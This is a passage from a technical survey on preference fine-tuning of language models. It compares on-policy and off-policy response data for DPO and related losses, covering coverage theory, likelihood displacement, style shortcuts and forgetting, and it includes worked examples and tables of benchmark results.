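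Suppose a model can give four responses, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. A and B stand for on-policy responses, which the model often writes, and C and D for off-policy ones. A reflects a bad habit, such as telling the gym customer flatly that the gym can charge. The table shows the result of raising the chosen response's logit by 1 and lowering the rejected response's logit by 1.

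| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B over A | On-policy | On-policy | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| D over A | Off-policy | On-policy | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| B over C | On-policy | Off-policy | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| D over C | Off-policy | Off-policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

For "B over A", the step multiplies B's 0.30 by $e$ (about 2.72) and divides A's 0.60 by $e$, giving 0.815 and 0.221. With C and D the total is 1.136, so A's share is 0.19. For "D over C", A and B keep their old weights and the total falls to 0.960, so A's share rises slightly to 0.62. C loses 5.6 percentage points, of which A, the bad habit, gains 2.5 and D, the response the judge preferred, gains 1.8.

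The preference for D over C may be correct, but the model rarely gives either response. A real network, however, has no separate logit for each response, so any change to its parameters also affects responses that it represents similarly. If the network treats A and C as the same kind of flat answer, training on "D over C" can make A less likely too. Off-policy training relies on this generalisation, which can also go wrong.

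### Coverage, and why fresh samples improve it

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, made an early experimental case for sampling from the current policy. In one experiment, they rewarded a language model for very short responses, which its reference model rarely wrote. Drawing smaller batches more often, so that each update used more recent samples, shortened the responses faster. When they instead rewarded responses of about average length, which the model already wrote, using more recent samples made little difference.

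On-policy sampling can reach unlikely responses in stages. If shorter responses are preferred, for example, the first batch contains a few that are shorter than usual, training makes them common, and the next batch contains some that are shorter still. Tajwar and colleagues scored the new samples with a reward model trained on the same preference data that the offline methods used, so the advantage over those methods didn't come from extra labels.

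They also tested whether it helps to lower the probability of bad responses, which they call a negative gradient. DPO, which does this, did better than imitating the chosen responses when good responses were unlikely under the reference model, and equally well when good responses were already common. DPO on fresh samples did better than either DPO on fixed data or imitation of fresh samples, again mainly when good responses were unlikely at the start.

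Kim and colleagues use coverage to explain why fresh samples help. They represent each response as a list of numerical features and assume that training adjusts the weights on these features. A comparison gives information only about features on which the two responses differ. So the data should vary in the same ways as the responses of the target policy $\pi^*$, the best policy for the RL objective.

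Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features of responses sampled from $\pi$. The coverage number is the smallest $C$ for which

$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi)$$

This means that no combination of features has more than $C$ times the variance under the target that it has under the policy that supplies the data. A policy identical to the target has a coverage number of 1, and larger numbers mean worse coverage. The coverage number is at most the largest ratio $\pi^*(y \mid s)/\pi(y \mid s)$. If the target gives D a probability of 0.60 and the current policy gives it 0.01, the ratio for D is 60. It falls to 6 once training raises the policy's probability of D to 0.10.

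The next step is to follow coverage from round to round. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's weights and the target's after $k$ rounds, $n$ the number of pairs in each round, and $C(r)$ the worst coverage number of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kim and colleagues prove that

$$r_{k+1}^2 \lesssim \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A smaller distance improves coverage, which reduces the distance further in the next round. With a large enough batch, the distance shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by sampling noise. A learner that keeps using samples from the starting policy, at distance $R$, still has the original $C(R)$.

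To get within $\varepsilon$ of the target, an offline learner needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case, while the on-policy learner needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. The coverage term $C(R)$ therefore multiplies $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the offline learner but only a logarithm for the on-policy learner. The proof assumes single-turn prompts, feedback that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a policy much simpler than a neural network.

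The experiments agree with the theory. On summarisation, a model trained for five passes over its own first batch of samples stopped improving early and then got worse, while one that drew new samples before each pass kept improving. In general chat, three passes over fixed data raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%. Training on new samples brought it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds. The offline data in the summarisation test came from the same model, so that result shows the effect of stale samples, not of responses written by another model. If another model supplied the responses, the offline bound would use that model's coverage number, which could be better or worse.

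Repeated training can cause problems even with fresh samples. Kim and colleagues show that REBEL, which, like REFUEL, learns from score differences, drifts towards a single highest-scoring response if each round uses the previous policy as its reference. In their experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected the scores for earlier rounds was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

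### How the chosen response can lose probability

In the four-response example, the chosen response always gains probability because its logit is the only one that rises, but in real models it often loses probability. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both responses became less likely on test data as well as on the training pairs.

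Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trace this to a growing imbalance. With $w = \beta\,\sigma(-u)$ and with $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the two probabilities, the derivatives of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{w}{\pi^+}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^-} = \frac{w}{\pi^-}$$

As the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, the DPO loss's derivative with respect to it becomes far larger than the derivative with respect to the probability of the chosen response. Yan and colleagues argue that DPO then does little except suppress rejected responses. Chosen responses also become less likely because they share many tokens with rejected ones, and the lost probability spreads to responses that appear in no pair. These effects are the three Ds: the drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, the degradation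 into suppression, and the dispersion onto unseen responses.

The imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, because these derivatives are taken with respect to the probabilities, which training does not set directly. The gradients with respect to the two responses' logits are equal and opposite however small $\pi^-$ becomes. The chosen response's probability falls only if lowering the rejected one's also affects it through shared parameters.

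Yan and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a tiny network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it to unseen ones. To imitate on-policy data, they started both responses in a pair at a probability of 0.12, and for off-policy data they used a starting probability of 0.02. The effect was mild in the on-policy case.

They then trained two Baichuan 2 models on mathematics with all four combinations of sources. The on-policy responses were the best and worst of eight samples, as judged by GPT-4. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks from GPT-4.

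| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset solution | Model's own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Model's own | Qwen's | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen's | 26.8 | 46.6 |

For the smaller model, the order is the same as in the four-response example, where "B over A" weakened the bad habit most and "D over C" not at all. For the larger model, fully off-policy pairs scored within a point of fully on-policy ones, and both mixtures did about as well as no training. The larger model's results are much weaker evidence that off-policy responses are harmful in themselves.

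### Which pairs cause the fall

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers an explanation that depends on how likely the rejected response is. In the derivation above, the $\pi_k$ terms cancelled because both responses were choices at the same point. In real text, the terms stop cancelling after the first token where the two responses differ. The model then predicts each response's next token from different preceding text, and nothing there offsets the push against the rejected response.

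This kind of push lowers the rejected token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. For example, if four possible next tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, one step of size 1 against D raises A to 0.68 but lowers B to 0.25 and C to 0.06. The same step against A makes B, C and D more likely. Ren and Sutherland call the first result the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an already unlikely token moves probability to the most likely token.

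Off-policy rejected responses are often unlikely under the model before training starts. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on small Pythia and Qwen models and tracked the probability of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of both sides of each pair. Almost all of them became less likely, except the sequence of the model's top choices at each position, whose average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This may explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases after long DPO runs, though eight passes is much more than usual.

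To test the explanation, they first fine-tuned a model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, which made the rejected responses more likely before DPO began. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with the standard version, with either ChatGPT or Claude as judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. Teaching a model the worse answers first would not normally improve it, so this result is fairly good evidence for the squeezing effect.

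An on-policy pair can also have this problem if training keeps reusing it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the rejected response becomes less likely during DPO, which strengthens the squeezing effect. However, removing the push against rejected responses would have drawbacks. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that this push mainly affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs later in training, and suggests that it may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

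Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that on-policy pairs can fail for a different reason. Training can lower the probability of the chosen responses, which they call likelihood displacement. They produced this effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became much more likely.

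This happens because the network represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so what the two representations share largely cancels when the update subtracts one from the other. The update moves the model in the direction that remains, and "Yes" can lie further in that direction than "No" does.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. At each position, the network turns the text so far into a vector, from which it predicts the next token. If $H^+$ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one, then

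$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the network represents the two responses more similarly. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Training on low-scoring groups made the chosen responses more probable, while training on higher-scoring groups made them less probable, and the drop grew with the score. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict which pairs caused the drop.

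They then tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests. The model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the preferred one. After DPO on these on-policy pairs, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on human-labeled pairs from other models avoided this drop, as did training on only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

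*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing and displacement as one effect, but the two explanations give a developer different things to check. In a good pair, the model is fairly likely to write the rejected response, and the chosen response clearly differs from it. On-policy sampling meets the first condition, but two samples from one model may be nearly the same answer. Tajwar and colleagues saw chosen responses gain probability when Mistral 7B trained on pairs from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. With a smaller Pythia model and a different dataset, chosen and rejected responses both lost probability. They attribute the difference partly to the clearer contrast between responses in the Mistral pairs, though model size may also have mattered.

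### Learning the writer's style

Two responses from different models are distinct, but often in ways the model being trained shouldn't learn from. Suppose one model writes every chosen response with emojis and bullet points, while another writes every rejected response in plain paragraphs. The useful difference in the gym pair is the question about the notice clause, which is specific to that conversation. The style difference is the same in every pair, so its effect on the parameters builds up, and the model being trained can lower the DPO loss just by using more emojis.

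Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of how much of the difference between two responses is useful. DCRM stands for distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward-model score minus the rejected one's, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A high value means the chosen response is much better than the rejected one even though the two differ little.

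Huang and Goyal built datasets from the same 60,000 prompts and trained several small models on them. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with DCRM rescaled for readability. The last two columns are win rates in per cent, and the AlpacaEval rates are adjusted for length.

| Who wrote the pair | Edits | Log-probability gap | DCRM | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
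| No preference training | | | | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.2 itself | 434 | 120 | 7.53 | 22.8 | 18.9 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 370 | 85 | 3.15 | 24.6 | 15.9 |
| Mistral (7B) | 526 | 176 | 1.68 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model chooses | 542 | 228 | 1.17 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 542 | 228 | 0.44 | 10.3 | 14.9 |

The last two rows use the same responses and differ only in the labels. Always marking the stronger model's response as preferred halved the AlpacaEval score. Two Llama models were each tested on four measures, and this rule left the model below its starting point in six of the eight cases. *TurnWise* used a similar rule for its pairs from GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

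To find out what the models had learned, Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between a trained model's answers and the original model's. When both answers in each training pair came from Llama 3.2, 37.5% of these differences were improvements in relevant qualities such as helpfulness. When the chosen answer always came from Gemma, the share was 23.3%, and the trained model had also picked up features of Gemma's style, such as its emojis.

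The comparison between one writer and two is confounded by how the pairs were selected. Each single-writer pair was the best and worst of five samples, whereas each two-writer pair had one sample from each model. When Huang and Goyal took five samples from both writers and selected the pair with the highest DCRM, the two-writer pairs raised Llama 3.2 to 24.5% on AlpacaEval, close to the 24.8% it reached with its own samples selected in the same way. For Llama-2-7B, the two-writer pairs still did clearly worse, at 16.8% against 22.4%.

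DCRM is only a rough guide. Its correlation with improvement on AlpacaEval was 0.59, compared with −0.55 for the log-probability gap alone. It also depends on a reward model, which may give higher scores to responses with emojis.

### Responses the model would not have found

The best argument for off-policy responses is that they can be better than anything the current model is likely to write. Suppose D is the best of the four responses. Two samples from the model include D only about 2% of the time, so most on-policy pairs compare worse answers. Five steps on "B over A" would reduce D's probability from 1% to about 0.02%, because B gains probability at D's expense. Five steps on "D over C" would raise it to 62%, and five on "D over A" to 79%. Real DPO steps shrink as the model separates the pair, but they change D's probability in the same direction.

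This is consistent with the theory. According to Kim and colleagues, on-policy and offline learners both need roughly $C(R)$ samples before they can learn much, because with fewer samples the starting policy may never produce a good response. Data from a stronger model may have better coverage from the start.

They also design a sampler that takes half its data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution computed before training. The fixed half contains comparisons that are informative about every feature. They prove that two rounds are then enough, and that the number of samples needed no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. However, the method requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, and their language-model experiments test other algorithms.

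Some practical evidence also supports this argument. Pairs written by Gemma 2, a larger model, raised Llama 3.2's AlpacaEval score slightly more than its own samples did, but raised its Arena-Hard score less. Huang and Goyal suggest this may be because Llama 3.2 gave the two Gemma responses in a pair fairly similar probabilities. Phi 3's and Llama 3's gains from GPT-4's answers also fit the argument, though SFT had made those answers less off-policy before DPO began.

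In the four-response example, "D over A" is an appealing compromise because it sets a better response from outside against the model's own bad habit. Yan and colleagues report that this combination is common in industry and describe it as harmful, but it was close to neutral in their own results. Compared with no preference training, the 13B model gained 0.6 points and the 33B model lost 0.3. The chosen response was always a textbook solution and the rejected one was always the model's own attempt, so the models may have learned to write like a textbook without getting better at mathematics.

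## How the source of the responses changes the trained model

Measuring how the source of the responses affects a model requires changing only that source and keeping the starting model, prompts, loss and judge the same. Many early comparisons tested DPO on a fixed dataset against reinforcement learning on fresh samples, so the algorithm changed along with the data. Later experiments come closer to isolating this effect, but nearly all train and test on single-turn prompts.

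### Fresh and stored samples under one loss

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), by Tang, Guo and colleagues, used the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. Like DPO, IPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, but it aims for a gap of fixed size. The offline runs used pairs from four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. The online runs used the same prompts but sampled both responses from the current policy. A preference model trained on the offline pairs labelled these samples, so the online runs had no extra human judgements.

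Tang and colleagues used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges, both to label the datasets and to determine the final win rates. Policies that drift far from the SFT model eventually get worse, so they compared policies at equal KL divergence from it. The online policies generally won more often, and the best online policy beat the best offline one on all four datasets.

A preference pair seems most useful while the policy is still likely to write its responses. To test whether better coverage explains the advantage of online training, researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. The new policy saw exactly the same responses as the online one, but it did little better than the ordinary offline policies, except on Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did no harm. Pairs in random order seem to help less because they often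 arrive too early or too late in training.

Offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model even when both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, which wrote far better responses than the SFT model. Pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from an early online policy worked better than pairs with one from an early online policy and one from a late one.

The gap also depended on the loss. When the policy only imitated the better response in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. This fits the finding that pushing down responses the model rarely writes can harm the model. The policies in the main runs had 770 million parameters. With larger policies, the shuffled data came closer to online training on two of three tasks.

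### Right answers and matters of taste

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) ran DPO on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 Instruct and the SFT version of Tülu 3, using the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback. The off-policy pairs came from the dataset's pool of models, which ranges from GPT-4 to small open models. The on-policy pairs came from the starting model and were not regenerated during training. The same reward model labelled both kinds. In the table, the AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-adjusted win rates, and the average covers eight other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common sense.

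| Training pairs | Tülu 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Tülu 3, average | Llama 3.1, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 59.7 | 24.4 | 60.9 |
| Off-policy | 14.2 | 60.0 | 27.9 | 61.7 |
| On-policy | 15.2 | 59.7 | 27.3 | 62.1 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 61.1 | 29.4 | 63.1 |

Overall, the two sources gave results within a point of each other, but the differences were larger when AlpacaEval 2 was split by type of request. For Llama 3.1, on-policy pairs gave scores 5.7 points higher than off-policy pairs on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. Answer length did not explain this pattern.

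A model may learn most about mathematics from its own mistakes, while responses from several sources give it more examples of how to tell a story. But the evidence is thin, because each category is only part of one benchmark and the scores, even for mathematics, measure whether a judge preferred the answer to GPT-4 Turbo's rather than whether it was correct.

The mixture did best in every column, and did best again with prompts from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Li and Khashabi report that its average advantage on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.03 points, but that figure matches only the Tülu 3 results. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 gives 3.0 points.

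Further experiments tested whether the pool helps only by adding variety. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, lowered Llama 3.1's win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking the model for deliberately different answers lowered it to 21.4%. The reward model scored all these responses far below those in the mixture, so variety without quality was of little use. Keeping only the best 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs and adding the same number of on-policy pairs improved the mixture further.

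### What the model can already do

Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 were both fairly capable to begin with. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared models of very different ability. They gave each model two rounds of DPO, using either on-policy or off-policy data in each round, and tried all four possible sequences. The off-policy pairs again came from UltraFeedback, and the preference model PairRM labelled every pair. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores.

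| Data in each round | Llama 3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from off-policy ones. Phi-2 got worse with its own responses and did best with two off-policy rounds, although all its scores were within two points of its starting score. Zephyr gained more from off-policy pairs in the first round. After that off-policy round, training on its own responses added 12.5 points, while training on more off-policy pairs added 3.0.

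Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing training into two stages. During "preference injection", the model rarely writes good responses, so it needs varied responses from other sources. During "preference fine-tuning", the model's own samples include good responses, and the quality of the training responses matters more than their variety.

To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were also off-policy but were better and less varied than the UltraFeedback pairs. At the start of training, the Llama 3 pairs added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round of UltraFeedback, they added 8.6, compared with 3.0 for a second round of UltraFeedback. The value of off-policy data changed with the state of the model, as the two-stage account predicts. Zephyr's own responses still helped more than Llama 3's after the UltraFeedback round, which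 suggests that on-policy sampling has some value beyond the quality of the responses.

They also propose a low-compute check of which stage a model is in. For each prompt, the preference model compares the current model's two responses with the two off-policy ones. If the current model wins more than half of these comparisons, the developer should train on its responses, and otherwise on the off-policy ones. At the start, Llama 3 won 62%, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%, and the recommended source was the better one for all three. After its off-policy round, Zephyr won 66%, and on-policy responses were then the better source. The check also worked for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that won 35% of comparisons and gained only from off-policy pairs.

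The comparisons failed to predict which data would help Zephyr more after an on-policy round. The model's responses won 58% of them, but it then gained more from off-policy pairs (8.5 points) than from on-policy pairs (5.5). Its responses won only 46% when the comparison was adjusted for length, so the unadjusted win rate may favor longer answers. The stages are also little help in choosing a safe loss. With SLiC-HF, another preference loss, an on-policy round after an off-policy one cut Llama 3's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%, whereas DPO raised it in the same situation.

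In practice, the check selects whichever source's responses the judge prefers. This would explain why Llama 3 gained more from its own responses here but more from GPT-4's in the WildFeedback experiments. UltraFeedback contains many responses from weak models, and GPT-4's responses were better than most of theirs.

### Better answers or bigger differences

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, directly tested how response quality affects training. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 on different pairings of chosen and rejected responses. When the rejected response was always the worst, changing the chosen response from the second-worst to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, changing the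 rejected response from the worst to the second-best lowered the score only to 33.6%.

A larger quality gap between the two responses usually comes with a better chosen response, so the two factors were also tested separately. Using better chosen responses while keeping the quality gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

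They support this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let $q^+$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $q^-$ that of rejected ones. If the dataset draws the two independently, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\left(\frac{q^+(y \mid s)}{q^-(y \mid s)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this simplifies to $q^+$. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the chosen responses limit how good the trained model can become.

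At the usual, smaller values of $\beta$, the formula's best policy can show the features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses much more often than the chosen responses do. Suppose there are only two possible answers to the gym customer's third message, one that asks about the notice clause and one that doesn't. The one that asks makes up 25% of the reference model's responses, 25% of the rejected responses and 50% of the chosen ones. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy asks 50% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it asks 75% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.9%. Real training stops long before it reaches this optimum.

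Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the direction of the difference between two responses can be enough to learn from. In a small test, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with different numbers of bold section headings. Before this training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference reduced it to 1.1.

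The same Tülu 3 model was then trained on preference pairs generated entirely by small models, with the larger model's response always marked as chosen. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Chosen writer's own score | Tülu 3's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
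| Original Tülu 3 pairs, many larger writers | | 63.0 |

Tülu 3 improved even when the chosen responses came from a model that scored more than 11 points below it. Data from the best pair of small models matched the original data, which relied on much larger models to write the responses and on GPT-4o to judge them. Relabelling the small pair's responses with GPT-4o gave a score of 62.9, no better than simply preferring the larger model's response.

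Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The update moves the student towards the stronger teacher's parameters and away from the weaker one's. The difference between the two teachers' parameters points partly towards the correct answer even if both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors add noise, but with many parameters this noise rarely reinforces the student's own errors.

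The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Using pairs from 21 combinations of Qwen 2.5 models, Geng and colleagues found that raising the quality of the chosen response helped until it reached about the level of the model in training, with little further gain after that. Their average score also comes largely from tests with checkable answers. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, using the best response as the chosen one instead of the second-worst added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.1 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The quality of the chosen response may therefore matter most for traits that a judge model rewards.

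Preference training can make a model worse even when the preferred responses are clearly better than the rejected ones. Tülu 3 was trained on pairs in which the preferred response came from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. It then performed worse than it had without preference training. During these runs, it became less likely to produce either response. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected responses were so much better than Tülu 3's own that the loss discouraged good behaviour.

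On-policy responses can be the chosen ones in a preference pair if the rejected ones come from a weaker model. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. More often, the model's own answer is the rejected one, paired with a better answer from another source. Pan and colleagues show that if these rejected responses always come from the current policy, DPO nearly reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen ones. With a small $\beta$, every pair has almost the same weight. The average gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples is zero, because probabilities sum to one, so the gradient contributions from the rejected responses nearly cancel out.

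Their experiment supports this. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses, and the two methods differed by less than a point on four other benchmarks. Including on-policy rejected responses in 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

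### Two open recipes

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the developers of one open model combined these sources. For each prompt, they sampled responses from four models in a large pool and asked GPT-4o to rate them. The highest-rated response became the chosen one, and a lower-rated response became the rejected one. The developers reused SFT prompts to build 96,911 off-policy pairs and 19,444 pairs they call on-policy. Each pair in the on-policy set compares a response from the Tülu SFT model with one from another model, so by a stricter definition these pairs are only half on-policy.

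The developers compared a fully off-policy set, a set in which every pair had one response from the SFT model, and a combination of the two. Including the SFT model's own responses raised the average score. None of the sets had pairs in which both responses came from that model, so the developers couldn't tell whether such pairs would help more. Replacing the responses in three existing datasets with new ones from the pool and relabelling them also improved results.

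Off-policy datasets differ widely in how much they improve a model. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same SFT version of Llama 3.1 on five public preference datasets with identical settings. Its average score over 14 benchmarks was 50.1 before preference training, 50.4 after training on HelpSteer, 51.4 after UltraFeedback and 54.0 after the Tülu 3 data. By comparison, Li and Khashabi's on- and off-policy averages differed by less than half a point. The five datasets also differ in prompts and size, so the differences in score aren't due only to which models wrote the responses. A separate reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of the datasets.

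*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a recipe that relies more on the contrast between a strong and a weak model. For one part of the data, Qwen 3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Another part used GPT as the judge. The developers also added multi-turn data, whose histories synthetically extend prompts from the Tülu 3 dataset. The two conversations in each pair differ only in the last assistant reply, because if they differed at several turns, one conversation could have the better reply at one turn and the worse reply at another. As in the *TurnWise* pairs, a strong and a weak model from the GPT or Qwen family wrote the final replies, so these pairs are off-policy in both history and responses.

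### Habits copied from the writers

When one model writes every chosen response and another every rejected one, the model in training can copy a difference in style, as Llama 3.2 did with Gemma's emojis. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well such a difference predicts the label. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen writer's responses with some feature, such as bullet points, and $p_r$ the share for the rejected writer. A classifier that looks only at this feature, and guesses when it can't tell, picks the chosen response with accuracy

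$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the writer of the chosen responses uses bullet points 80% of the time and the writer of the rejected responses 30% of the time, a model can identify the chosen response with 75% accuracy from bullet points alone, guessing at random when both or neither response has them. This is true even if bullet points do nothing for quality, and more data from the same two writers will not reduce the accuracy. With many writers, the effect partly averages out because a habit that appears in the chosen response in one pair may appear in the rejected response in another. Habits can also differ by subject. If one writer uses more bullet points than the other in mathematics but fewer in chat, the overall difference may be zero, but the model can still learn a shortcut within each subject.

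Curci and colleagues tested the effect of response source by regenerating the responses in the preference data for OLMo 2 1B. Originally, many models wrote the responses and an LLM judged them. The original data raised the model's average score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of writers lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other trained models also did worse with a single pair than with the original data. Adding writers without restoring the judge recovered part of the loss for most models, so the number of writers seems to matter independently of the judge.

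This is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' results, in which responses from a single pair of models worked as well as the pooled data for training both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 7B. The newer tests used responses from the Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, while Geng and colleagues' best results came from Qwen 2.5. The trained models and prompts also differed. How well a single pair works may depend on how similarly the two models write.

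Developers can control length directly by filtering the preference pairs, but this leaves the responses' other habits in place. Olmo 3 reports that larger models wrote longer responses, so its developers kept only chat and multi-turn pairs whose two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

### Loss of earlier abilities

Training on new data can also weaken abilities the model already had, which researchers call forgetting. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) varied both the source of the responses and the training method. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, and scored them with a reward model. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response scoring about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one. They then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a smaller model, and trained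 EuroLLM-9B on each set.

The table gives the change in EuroLLM-9B's score on EuroEval, a collection of language tests, averaged over seven languages. In all four runs, the training data covered all seven languages.

| Training method | EuroLLM-9B's own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| SFT on the best response | 0.0 | −6.8 |

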